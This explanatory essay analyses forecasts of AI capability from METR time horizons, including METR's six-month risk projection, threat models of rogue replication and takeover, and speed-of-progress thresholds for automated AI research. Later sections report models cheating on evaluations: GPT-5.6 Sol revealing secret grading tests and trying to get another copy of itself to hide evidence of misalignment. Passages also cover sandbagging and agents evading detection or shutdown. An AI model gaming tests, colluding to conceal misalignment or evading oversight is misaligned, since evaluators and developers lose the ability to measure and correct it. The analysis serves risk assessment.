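An error in the threshold shifts the projected date by only months if the threshold and the indicator are on the same scale. They may not be if the threat model concerns research inside an AI company and the indicator is a benchmark of tidy, self-contained tasks. Naam puts the 80% time horizon (the task length at which models succeed four times out of five) at about 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at nine minutes for Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

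A factor of 33 is five doublings. If performance on real work improved as fast as performance on the benchmark, an analyst could correct the projected date by adding the time five doublings take, between 15 months and 2.7 years. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's curve. At that slower pace, the number of doublings to add would keep rising.

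For some abilities there is no growth rate to extrapolate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A score of zero has no doubling time, so if a threshold depends on this kind of judgement, the formula can't predict when models will reach it, however fast the time horizon grows on other tasks.

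Even on METR's own scale, doublings of the time horizon may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty barely increases between two and 30 minutes, and rises by a nearly constant amount per doubling elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

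Models covered most of that easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached about 40. A doubling time fitted to models since 2023 includes those easy doublings, so it may be too short for a forecast that starts at 12 hours. But growth stayed fast afterwards. The time horizon doubled about every 104 days between GPT-5, at 214 minutes in August 2025, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours six months later. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cautions that this recent acceleration may be a statistical artefact, because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence to set an upper bound on the estimate.

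### Whether the curve is flattening

The formula also fails if the doublings slow down. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that this is as plausible as continued exponential growth. They took METR's time horizons for 15 models, each among the best of its day, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

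h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing of the rise. A sigmoid looks exponential at first, climbs fastest at its inflection point, and then levels off towards the ceiling. METR had reported that a sigmoid fit put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they released their paper.

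Later models have exceeded the ceiling implied by the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 minutes that July, so the fit implies a ceiling of very roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released only days after the last model in the dataset, reached 289 minutes on the same tasks. Its confidence interval began at 110 minutes, so that result alone was not enough to reject the fit. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16. METR measured those two on its revised tasks, where GPT-5 had scored 55% higher than on the original ones, but even a ceiling 55% higher would be only about five hours.

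The curve that Ge and colleagues compared with METR's exponential had looked like an excellent fit, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they measured errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon. In minutes, a 20% error on a model with a three-hour horizon counts far more than a twofold error on a model with a four-minute horizon, so the newest few models largely determine the result. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

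They also offer a more elaborate model that is harder to dismiss:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

In this version, b is the ability of the base model and r is what training in step-by-step reasoning adds (zero for models without it). Each follows its own sigmoid, with inflection points in November 2024 for b and June 2026 for r. Ge and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version, a product of staggered sigmoids keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. If they are right, the straight line on METR's chart reflects a series of well-timed breakthroughs, and it will continue only if there is another.

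The elaborate model stays close to METR's long-run exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. Extending METR's seven-month trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, gives about six and a half hours for that July, or ten with the 55% adjustment for the new tasks. AI models had passed both figures by February. The elaborate model's forecast was therefore also too low, but its central idea could still be right, because growth could level off at a higher ceiling. With the tasks it was using, METR could not measure reliably above 16 hours, so it would have missed a plateau just beyond that point. Newsroom America relays that the November update, which has longer tasks, still shows exponential improvement in some capabilities.

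METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't fit sigmoids because, when the data cover only the early part of the curve, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. The 200-minute ceiling that proved wrong is an example. For the same reason, METR's data can't rule out a ceiling.

A specific cause for a slowdown would be more informative than another curve. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* proposes that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't once it is a large part. This slowdown would delay a crossing but not prevent it. If the time horizon doubled twice more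 at 89 days each and then returned to doubling every 196 days, it would reach a working month after 531 days instead of 338.

### Whether the curve is steepening

There is also an argument that growth will at some point be faster than exponential if anyone builds an AI that can do everything people can. Such an AI could complete tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so the doublings would have to speed up at some point beforehand. METR calls this a good argument, but it doesn't establish when the change would begin.

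The AI Futures Project's forecasting model includes a "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" for how much harder each doubling is than the previous one. METR notes that changing this parameter alone can move the projected arrival of the first "automated coder", an AI that could take over all the coding at an AI company, between 2028 and 2050. Forecasters have little data for setting it.

Whether doublings speed up or slow down matters little when the threshold is a working month, but a lot when it is a fully automated research company. In a simplified calculation, the first doubling takes 89 days. If each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, models reach 167 hours, or a working month, after 293 days. If each takes 10% more time, they need 389 days, only about three months longer. But 20 doublings take just over two years in the first case and 14 years in the second, compared with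 about five years at a constant pace. If each doubling keeps taking 10% less time, infinitely many of them fit into 890 days.

The strongest evidence of steepening comes from inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined the company's internal data and found that models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's own capability index. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't verify the finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise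 continued at the same rate.

Even if the finding is right, it compares only two periods. Growth may have moved to a new constant pace, in which case the formula still works with a shorter doubling time. Or it may still be accelerating, in which case any constant doubling time will eventually be too long.

### Which date to report

With this much uncertainty, a forecaster should estimate a range of dates and report the end that fits the claim. The forecaster should use an early percentile, a date by which a crossing is still unlikely, to reassure readers that models will not cross the threshold before a certain date, but a late percentile to warn that models will have crossed it by a certain date.

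Suppose a forecaster in March 2026 combined the confidence intervals for Opus 4.6's time horizon (5.3 to 66 hours) and for the doubling time since 2023 (107 to 161 days). If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped (on a logarithmic scale for the time horizon), there is about a 5% chance that models pass 167 hours, a working month, within 280 days of February 2026, an even chance within 498 days, and a 95% chance within about 715 days. A forecaster willing to be wrong one time in 20 could offer the reassurance that models won't pass 167 hours before November 2026, or the warning that they will by January 2028. If the forecaster used the median date for both, each claim would be wrong half the time. Readers of a headline that models "could" reach a working month by November 2026 would need to know that the chance is about 5%.

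This range is still too narrow because it doesn't allow for changes in the growth rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gave a wider range in 2025, projecting that AI would reach month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031. METR's central estimate on the long-run trend was 2030. By early 2026, the faster rates pointed to 2027, which is still within the wider range.

### A forecast that has nearly resolved

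Forecasters can learn whether their ranges are too narrow only by comparing many of those ranges with actual outcomes. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list a lack of forecasts with known outcomes as one of the field's weaknesses. They advise planners to use forecasts to prepare for several plausible futures instead of relying on a single date.

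One useful test comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute asked a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and members of the public to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The best value when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

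That already exceeded the public's median, with more than seven months to go. The experts' median was only 18 minutes higher, and the time horizon would grow by that much in less than four weeks even at the slowest of METR's three rates.

The formula can also be used in reverse to work out the doubling time a forecast implies. The panel forecast a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, which is 1.2 doublings in 255 days, or one every 216 days. The superforecasters' median implies a doubling every 209 days, and the public's implies one every 255 days. All three groups therefore expected slower growth than METR's long-run trend of one doubling every 196 days, and much slower growth than the recent trend of one every 131 days. The recent trend would have given a forecast of almost six hours.

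Part of the miss arose because the record changes only when METR publishes a result for a better model, so it stays flat for weeks and then jumps. The panel started from 1.5 hours, an old record that was about to be broken. A forecaster who counted doublings from that figure would also have started too low.

The same panel forecast when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Mythos Preview is at 3 hours 6 minutes, 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. Even if each doubling took 196 days, the trend would reach eight hours in early 2027. Naam's comparison with OpenAI implies that benchmark-based estimates had reached almost nine hours by November 2026.

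## A full example: METR's six-month projection for autonomous agents

In November 2025 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, that goes from threat models to a conclusion about risk. METR concluded that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a command line) would pose little risk of two specific dangers over the next six months, as long as progress stayed on trend. To support this conclusion, METR needed a time horizon that the agents would probably not exceed, and a reason to think that agents with that time horizon would still be too weak to be dangerous. It calculated the time horizon in detail, but relied mostly on examples and past experience to argue that the agents would be too weak.

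### Two dangers and a period of six months

METR's underlying worry is an AI takeover, in which AI systems disempower the world's governments and perhaps kill large numbers of people. It thinks the abilities needed for that are far off, so it looks for two earlier ones that would make a takeover much more plausible. The first is making AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI help, or otherwise causing explosive growth in AI capabilities. The second is "rogue replication", in which an AI acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run without people, and evades attempts to shut it down. METR considers a takeover unlikely while AI systems have neither ability, though it allows that there may be other routes to one.

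METR left several dangers out of the evaluation, including misuse, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, and most kinds of sabotage by a model inside an AI company. It had covered sabotage when it evaluated GPT-5, but had since found it hard to decide which kinds to include, and thought a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the developer.

Both of the chosen dangers can arise inside a company before it releases a model, so testing a finished model isn't enough. METR therefore also tried to put an upper limit on what OpenAI might build next. Its GPT-5 evaluation extended the reassurance to "incremental development", defined as a gain in capability no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR later recognised that this was circular, because it amounted to saying that future models would be safe if they were not much more capable. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max,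 it used a fixed period of six months instead, which made the reassurance a claim that could turn out to be wrong.

### Measuring the present value

METR ran the model on its original set of 170 tasks. It allowed up to 32 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, its largest budget so far, although going beyond five million helped only modestly. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes on the same tasks. The gain was between those expected from METR's seven-month and four-month doubling times, so METR saw no break in the trend.

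Because METR's conclusion is reassuring, the dangerous mistake would be to underestimate the model's ability. METR therefore looked for reasons why the true figure might be higher. The model had failed some tasks because they were broken or ambiguous. It had also failed some for cheating. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of these and marked them as failures. The table shows how the estimate changes under more generous scoring.

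| Scoring | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 2 h 42 min |
| Leaving out seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counting cheating as success | about 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes | about 5 h 15 min |

With both changes, the confidence interval ran from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR considered even this far from concerning.

The model might also have performed better with better supporting software, but it did worse with OpenAI's own Codex software than with METR's, reaching a time horizon below an hour. METR also examined 81 records of the model's reasoning for signs that it had failed on purpose and found none. METR admits that this evidence is weak. It expects such a model to recognise the tests easily, and a model that hid its ability might not write that down in its reasoning.

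### Projecting to April 2026

METR next resampled its data, drawing tasks and attempts at random, with repeats allowed, to create many versions of its dataset. From each version, it calculated how fast OpenAI's models had improved over the past few years and the present time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Taking both numbers from the same version matters because a set of tasks that suits the newest models raises the starting point and steepens the trend. Drawing them separately would have produced fewer cases in which both were high, making METR's upper limit too low.

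METR then moved the starting point 60 days earlier, because OpenAI might have been using a similarly capable model internally before releasing this one. This raises all later projected time horizons by 24% if the time horizon doubles every 196 days, and by 60% if it doubles every 89 days.

Finally, METR took the 97.5th percentile for each future date, the value that only one version in 40 exceeds. For April 2026 it was 13 hours 25 minutes. A central estimate for that month, starting from 2 hours 42 minutes with the same head start and a doubling every 196 days, would have been between five and six hours.

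METR believed that most extrapolations from its data would give an upper limit below 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as the ceiling for its verdict. To reach 20 hours within six months, even with the head start, the time horizon would have had to double about every 84 days. Two months later, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. Growth only slightly faster than that would have reached the ceiling, even though 20 hours is more than seven times 2 hours 42 minutes.

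The 97.5th percentile also doesn't mean that METR was 97.5% sure. The percentile comes from resampling past data, which can't account for a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power. METR said its reassurance didn't cover either. It also noted that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

### Why METR considered 20 hours safe

METR judged that agents with a time horizon of 20 hours would not be capable enough to pose either danger, but it did not say what time horizon would be enough. The projection can still be reassuring without that number if there is good reason to believe the number is above 20 hours.

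METR began with examples of tasks that take an expert more than 20 hours, which agents below the ceiling would fail at least half the time. They include rebuilding a video game just by interacting with it and writing a program that tells people when and where to stargaze. METR had the stargazing task and a text adventure game task ready to use. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it failed all five attempts at each, though one attempt at the stargazing program got part of the way. Failing at a stargazing program doesn't tell us much about an agent's chances of escaping human control. Another of METR's examples, setting up a system to run a language model that keeps working when hardware fails, is more relevant. A rogue agent could use such a system to keep itself running, and succeeding at the setup half the time might be enough.

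METR comes closest to deriving a threshold in its argument about research speed. If checking an agent's code takes a researcher more than a tenth of the time that writing it would have taken, even a very fast agent can't make the researcher ten times as fast. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires agents whose work people hardly need to check. METR expected agents below the ceiling to be too unreliable for this. Their 80% time horizon would probably be about a quarter of their 50% time horizon, and METR expected them to fail more than one time in five on tasks that take a day. This is a sound reason to doubt a tenfold speed-up, but the argument depends on how often agents make mistakes and how long people take to find them. METR didn't work out which time horizon would bring checking time below a tenth of writing time.

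METR argued, without giving numbers, that an agent attempting rogue replication would face opponents, such as police and fraud-prevention teams, and would need to be far more reliable at much more complex operations.

Both arguments rely on METR's experience that agents do worse in practice than on tests. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party. In a METR study from early 2025, experienced open-source developers gained little or no productivity from AI, even on short tasks, although models already had time horizons of about an hour. These observations concern earlier agents. METR projected how much the time horizon would grow in six months, but not how much the gap between tests and practice would change. If developers made agents much more dependable in messy settings, the danger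 could grow a lot while the time horizon stayed below 20 hours.

The verdict also depends on statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify. OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it had shared any technique or internal tool known to drastically improve performance. If any of this was false, the measured time horizon and the projection based on it could be too low.

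OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling. METR had already chosen the 60-day head start, and after seeing the information it considered the ceiling justified. Readers can't check its reasons, and the length of the head start matters. If OpenAI's internal models had been 180 days ahead instead of 60, the projection for April would have risen from 13 hours 25 minutes to about 20 and a half hours, even with the slow doubling time of 196 days.

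OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response, but it still warns the public not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information.

### Software hours and the abilities behind the threats

METR built its test from software tasks partly because the threats it worries about most depend on skill in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, METR researcher David Rein says in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. He gives two other reasons that have less to do with danger, which are that AI developers concentrate on these fields and that a computer can grade the results. He accepts that a test built this way may overstate what AI can do elsewhere.

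METR's tasks are at least the right kind for automated AI research. In one, the model has to repair a small neural network with scrambled embeddings (the numbers that represent each word), which takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours. Rogue replication also requires skills that METR's tasks hardly cover, such as getting money and dealing with companies that check who their customers are.

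METR illustrates how much this could matter in a January 2026 note on the limits of the time horizon. Given the 40- to 100-fold gap between software tasks and on-screen computer work, an agent at the 20-hour ceiling could do only 12 to 30 minutes of on-screen work. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with about two hours on METR's original software tasks.

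These comparisons are rough because METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which extended the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use, relied on benchmarks with less detailed and often less robust data. An agent can also avoid the screen when a company lets customers rent servers by typed commands, so poor vision would hold it back only at steps without that option.

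Reliability is another weak link between the time horizon and the threat. METR notes that some tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR's fitted curve gives the task length for any success rate p:

t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% time horizon of about 30 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.8. The formula then gives a 98% time horizon of about a minute and a half. An agent at the 20-hour ceiling with an equally steep curve would have one of about ten minutes. These figures only illustrate the drop, because the data can't support estimates at such high success rates. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

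The reliability a rogue agent needs depends on the consequences of failure. If one company refuses to rent it a server, it can try another, so a 50% success rate is enough. But if it alerts a bank's fraud department, it may lose the account and the money in it. An agent with a 50% average success rate may also be much more reliable on some tasks than others. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that could carry out a plan using only tasks it always completes would be more dangerous than we would expect from its average success rate.

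METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear goals and no need for knowledge of earlier work. When METR had people judge agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, the agents did substantially worse. A time horizon may not make sense for some kinds of work. If longer jobs aren't harder for a model, no particular length marks the limit of its ability. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, and METR does not know why there was no correlation.

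Most of these limits support METR's verdict, because they suggest that 20 hours on the test corresponds to much less in practice. But one works against it, because METR counts only work that can't easily be split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour problems therefore count as a one-hour task. If rogue replication consists largely of short, separate jobs, such as renting a server, copying files to it and paying the bill, the time horizon it requires could be far below 20 hours. METR's verdict would then depend entirely on agents being too unreliable or too easy to catch.

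### What happened by spring 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February 2026 with a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, below the 13 hours 25 minutes that METR had projected for April. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, for which Metavert gives a time horizon of at least 16 hours and a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The 16-hour figure is above the April projection, but it is only a lower bound, so we can't tell whether the model also exceeds the 20-hour ceiling.

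This is an imperfect test of the projection because METR changed its tasks in the meantime. The revised set raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 11%. Raising the projection by 55% would put it at almost 21 hours, well above 16, while raising it by 11% would put it at just under 15 hours, which Mythos Preview would have exceeded. Choosing between these corrections would require running the new models on the old tasks.

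The developer was different too. METR had extrapolated the growth of OpenAI's models and relied on OpenAI's statements, and its reassurance covered only OpenAI's agents, not AI agents in general. OpenAI's models seem to have stayed well within the projection. According to an AI-generated news article by Smith, GPT-5.4, which METR added to its chart in April, has a time horizon of about 5.7 hours when cheating counts as failure. This is a weak source, but the figure is close to the five to six hours on METR's long-run trend.

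Some of METR's more specific expectations are easier to check. It had predicted that agents would probably still fail the task with the scrambled embeddings more than 20% of the time. Opus 4.5 succeeded in half its attempts and Opus 4.6 in all of them. Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at three other public AI research tasks, and these few tasks account for much of its time horizon. But Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon was only about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% time horizon, whereas METR had expected about a quarter. METR's curve probably exaggerates this gap, because a few failures on very easy tasks make the whole curve shallower.

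METR's confidence intervals are also wide. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. METR replies that the errors are largely shared. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's time horizon, so comparisons between models are more accurate than the individual figures. This defends METR's ranking of models and the general shape of its trend, but not comparisons with a fixed ceiling of 20 hours, because the same error moves every model closer to that ceiling.

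### GPT-5.6 Sol and the end of the scale

In June 2026, METR evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could not obtain a usable time horizon. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade the task. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

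METR's standard practice is to mark such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five working years), but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

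The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice changed the estimate by about half a doubling, and METR could reassure readers about that model by showing that even the generous figure was low. For GPT-5.6 Sol, only the strict figure is below the 20-hour ceiling from November.

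The strict figure is a reasonable measure of whether the model can do honest software work. It is harder to justify using it as reassurance about rogue replication, where an agent would break rules and exploit weaknesses in other people's systems. METR's method counts an attempt as a failure if the model finds a way into hidden files, but a rogue agent would use that ability. The generous figure isn't a good measure of the ability either, because a badly protected answer key may be much easier to get at than a bank account.

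METR also has very few tasks at the lengths that matter. The revised set contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. By Metavert's count, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR has none above 30 hours. It found that an estimated task length can easily be off by a factor of three or four, and that the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels, because the highest estimates in noisy data tend to be too high. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already described the revised set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of its tasks.

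Signs of this limit appeared in November 2025. To estimate the longest time horizon its original tasks could measure, METR imagined an agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. This agent's time horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR took this to mean that the test could measure at least that much, so a somewhat higher result might still have been meaningful. But the ceiling of 20 hours was above both figures. If a model had crossed it, METR's test might not have distinguished a time horizon of 20 hours from one of 40.

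METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It believed the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In November METR had used a measurement to check that the trend still held, but in June it relied partly on the trend to make up for a missing measurement. This is a weaker basis for reassurance, because METR had said its projections could not cover a model that broke the trend.

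METR also took some comfort from the cheating itself, because OpenAI had noticed bad behaviour during internal use and reported it to METR. This included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR took the reports as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more serious tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. That inference is plausible for a model that misbehaves openly, but it weakens as models improve. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. An outside evaluator that only tests a model before release can't distinguish hidden misbehaviour from a real improvement in behaviour, and METR thinks it would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

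Other recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, have no published time horizon, according to METR's tracker. METR has limited staff and publishes a figure only when it is confident in it, so a model may be missing because METR had no time to test it or couldn't measure it well. The chart doesn't show which reason applies, and the models METR couldn't measure well may well include some of the most capable.

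## Automated AI research: thresholds set on the speed of progress

A threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons usually describes what a model can do. For automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, the largest developers have also set thresholds on how quickly models improve. A company could cross one of these because its models were improving much faster than they used to, even if no model had reached a particular test score.

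### Why speed is the trigger

Deriving a threshold from expected harm requires a record of attempts, successes and losses. Anterola and colleagues think this is not yet feasible for automated AI research, which has no precedent. It could also cause harm in more than one way. Faster progress could give attackers better tools before defenders had dealt with the previous ones, and it might make new models harder to understand and therefore to control.

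In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) call the first of these problems "adaptation lag". They estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If AI progress doubled in speed, a two-year project would finish after four years' worth of progress at the old pace. At five times the speed, it would finish after ten years' worth.

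They also define a threshold for automation that doesn't depend on speed. A company has automated most of its research and engineering when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. It could meet that threshold while its models improved at the same pace as before, for example because limited computing power still delayed experiments.

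How much harm a given speed of AI progress would cause is still a matter of opinion. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute that defined a threefold acceleration of AI progress. The forecasting targets included COVID-level disasters and unprecedented changes in global energy consumption. Experts also disagree about how likely a dramatic acceleration is, according to *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The report nevertheless recommends preparing for one now.

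### Three rules and a common floor

OpenAI's rule concerns a model that causes a generational improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024". The April 2026 version of Anthropic's rule refers to "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no number.

| Rule | Speed required | Duration | Compared with |
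|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 times | several months | 2024 |
| Anthropic | 2 times | one year | progress without significant AI contributions |
| Google DeepMind | "substantially" faster | not stated | historical rates |
| Anterola and colleagues | at least 5 times | at least 3 months | a fixed past trend |

Anterola and colleagues propose the last rule as a minimum that all three companies could accept. To reconcile Anthropic's factor of two with OpenAI's factor of five, they compare how far each would put a company ahead of the trend. A year at double speed yields one extra year of progress. At five times the usual speed, each month yields four extra months, so three months yield the same extra year. The two thresholds match only if OpenAI's "several months" means three and progress in 2024 was about as fast as in the longer period that Anthropic once used as its baseline.

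The two rules can still lead to different conclusions about the same company. A developer that progressed at double speed for three years would gain three extra years of progress. It would meet the speed condition in Anthropic's rule after the first year but never come near five times the trend. The common floor would therefore miss a moderate acceleration however long it lasted. Anterola and colleagues leave companies free to adopt stricter thresholds, and this gap is a good reason to do so.

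They also require a fixed baseline. If a company kept updating its trend line with recent models, each acceleration would make the next one look normal, and progress could become many times faster without ever departing from the trend.

### Testing for a break in the trend

To measure progress, Anterola and colleagues favour the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind it, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted this equation:

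score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. When models reach the top of easier benchmarks, harder ones can still measure their ability, so the scale extends beyond any single test. The best models' ability rose by a roughly constant amount each year, even though the equation included no information about dates.

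The test for a break compares a company's newest leading model with an earlier one:

r = (C₂ − C₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the two models' scores, and t₁ and t₂ are their release dates. The company has crossed the threshold if r is at least five times the baseline slope and the models were released at least three months apart. If it releases models less than three months apart, the comparison uses an older model.

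On Epoch AI's index, the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. To cross the proposed floor, a company would have to progress at five times that rate, or 75 points a year, for three months, which is a gain of about 19 points. The best score rose by 17 points, from 150 to 167, in the 13 months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

Ho and colleagues found a close relation between ability and time horizon, so this jump can also be expressed as a change in time horizon. Their equation implies that the time horizon doubles about every four months at the normal pace. At five times that pace, it would double every 25 days and grow about twelvefold in three months. If a model had a time horizon of 12 hours, its successor three months later would have one of around 150 hours, nearly a working month.

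Anterola and colleagues applied their test to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index. They compared it with Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos, because Opus 4.6 had come out only 61 days before. That is an increase of 43.6 points a year. The baseline was the slope between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore 2.66 times as fast as the baseline, which was not enough to cross the threshold. Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

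But 2.66 is above the factor of two in Anthropic's rule. Four months of data can't show that a company will keep up the pace for a year, and a slope based on two models is sensitive to small errors in their scores. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart. If the scores for Opus 4.5 and Mythos were each off by one point in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 2.3 or as high as 3.0. That is precise enough to rule out a ratio of five, but we would need data from more models to judge whether progress has passed the twofold threshold.

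### Why a time horizon does not give a speed-up

A company's researchers could use models with a time horizon of a week and work only slightly faster than before. The speed-up depends on how much of the work the models take over. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and at no cost, people still have to do the rest, which takes 1 − f of the original time:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

Automating half the work at most doubles the speed. A fivefold speed-up requires 80%, and the tenfold speed-up in METR's threat model requires 90%.

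Checking AI output reduces these figures. If checking takes a fraction c of the time people would have needed to do the automated work themselves, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − f + cf). With 90% of the work automated and c at 0.1, the speed-up falls from 10 to about 5.3.

A time horizon doesn't give us f or c. To estimate f, an analyst would have to know how research time is divided among tasks and which of those tasks models can do reliably. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, as in rebuilding an existing program, but do much worse when the work needs strategic judgement. If choosing experiments and interpreting their results took up 40% of a researcher's time, automating everything else perfectly would make the researcher 2.5 times as fast, whether the models' time horizon was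 a week or a year.

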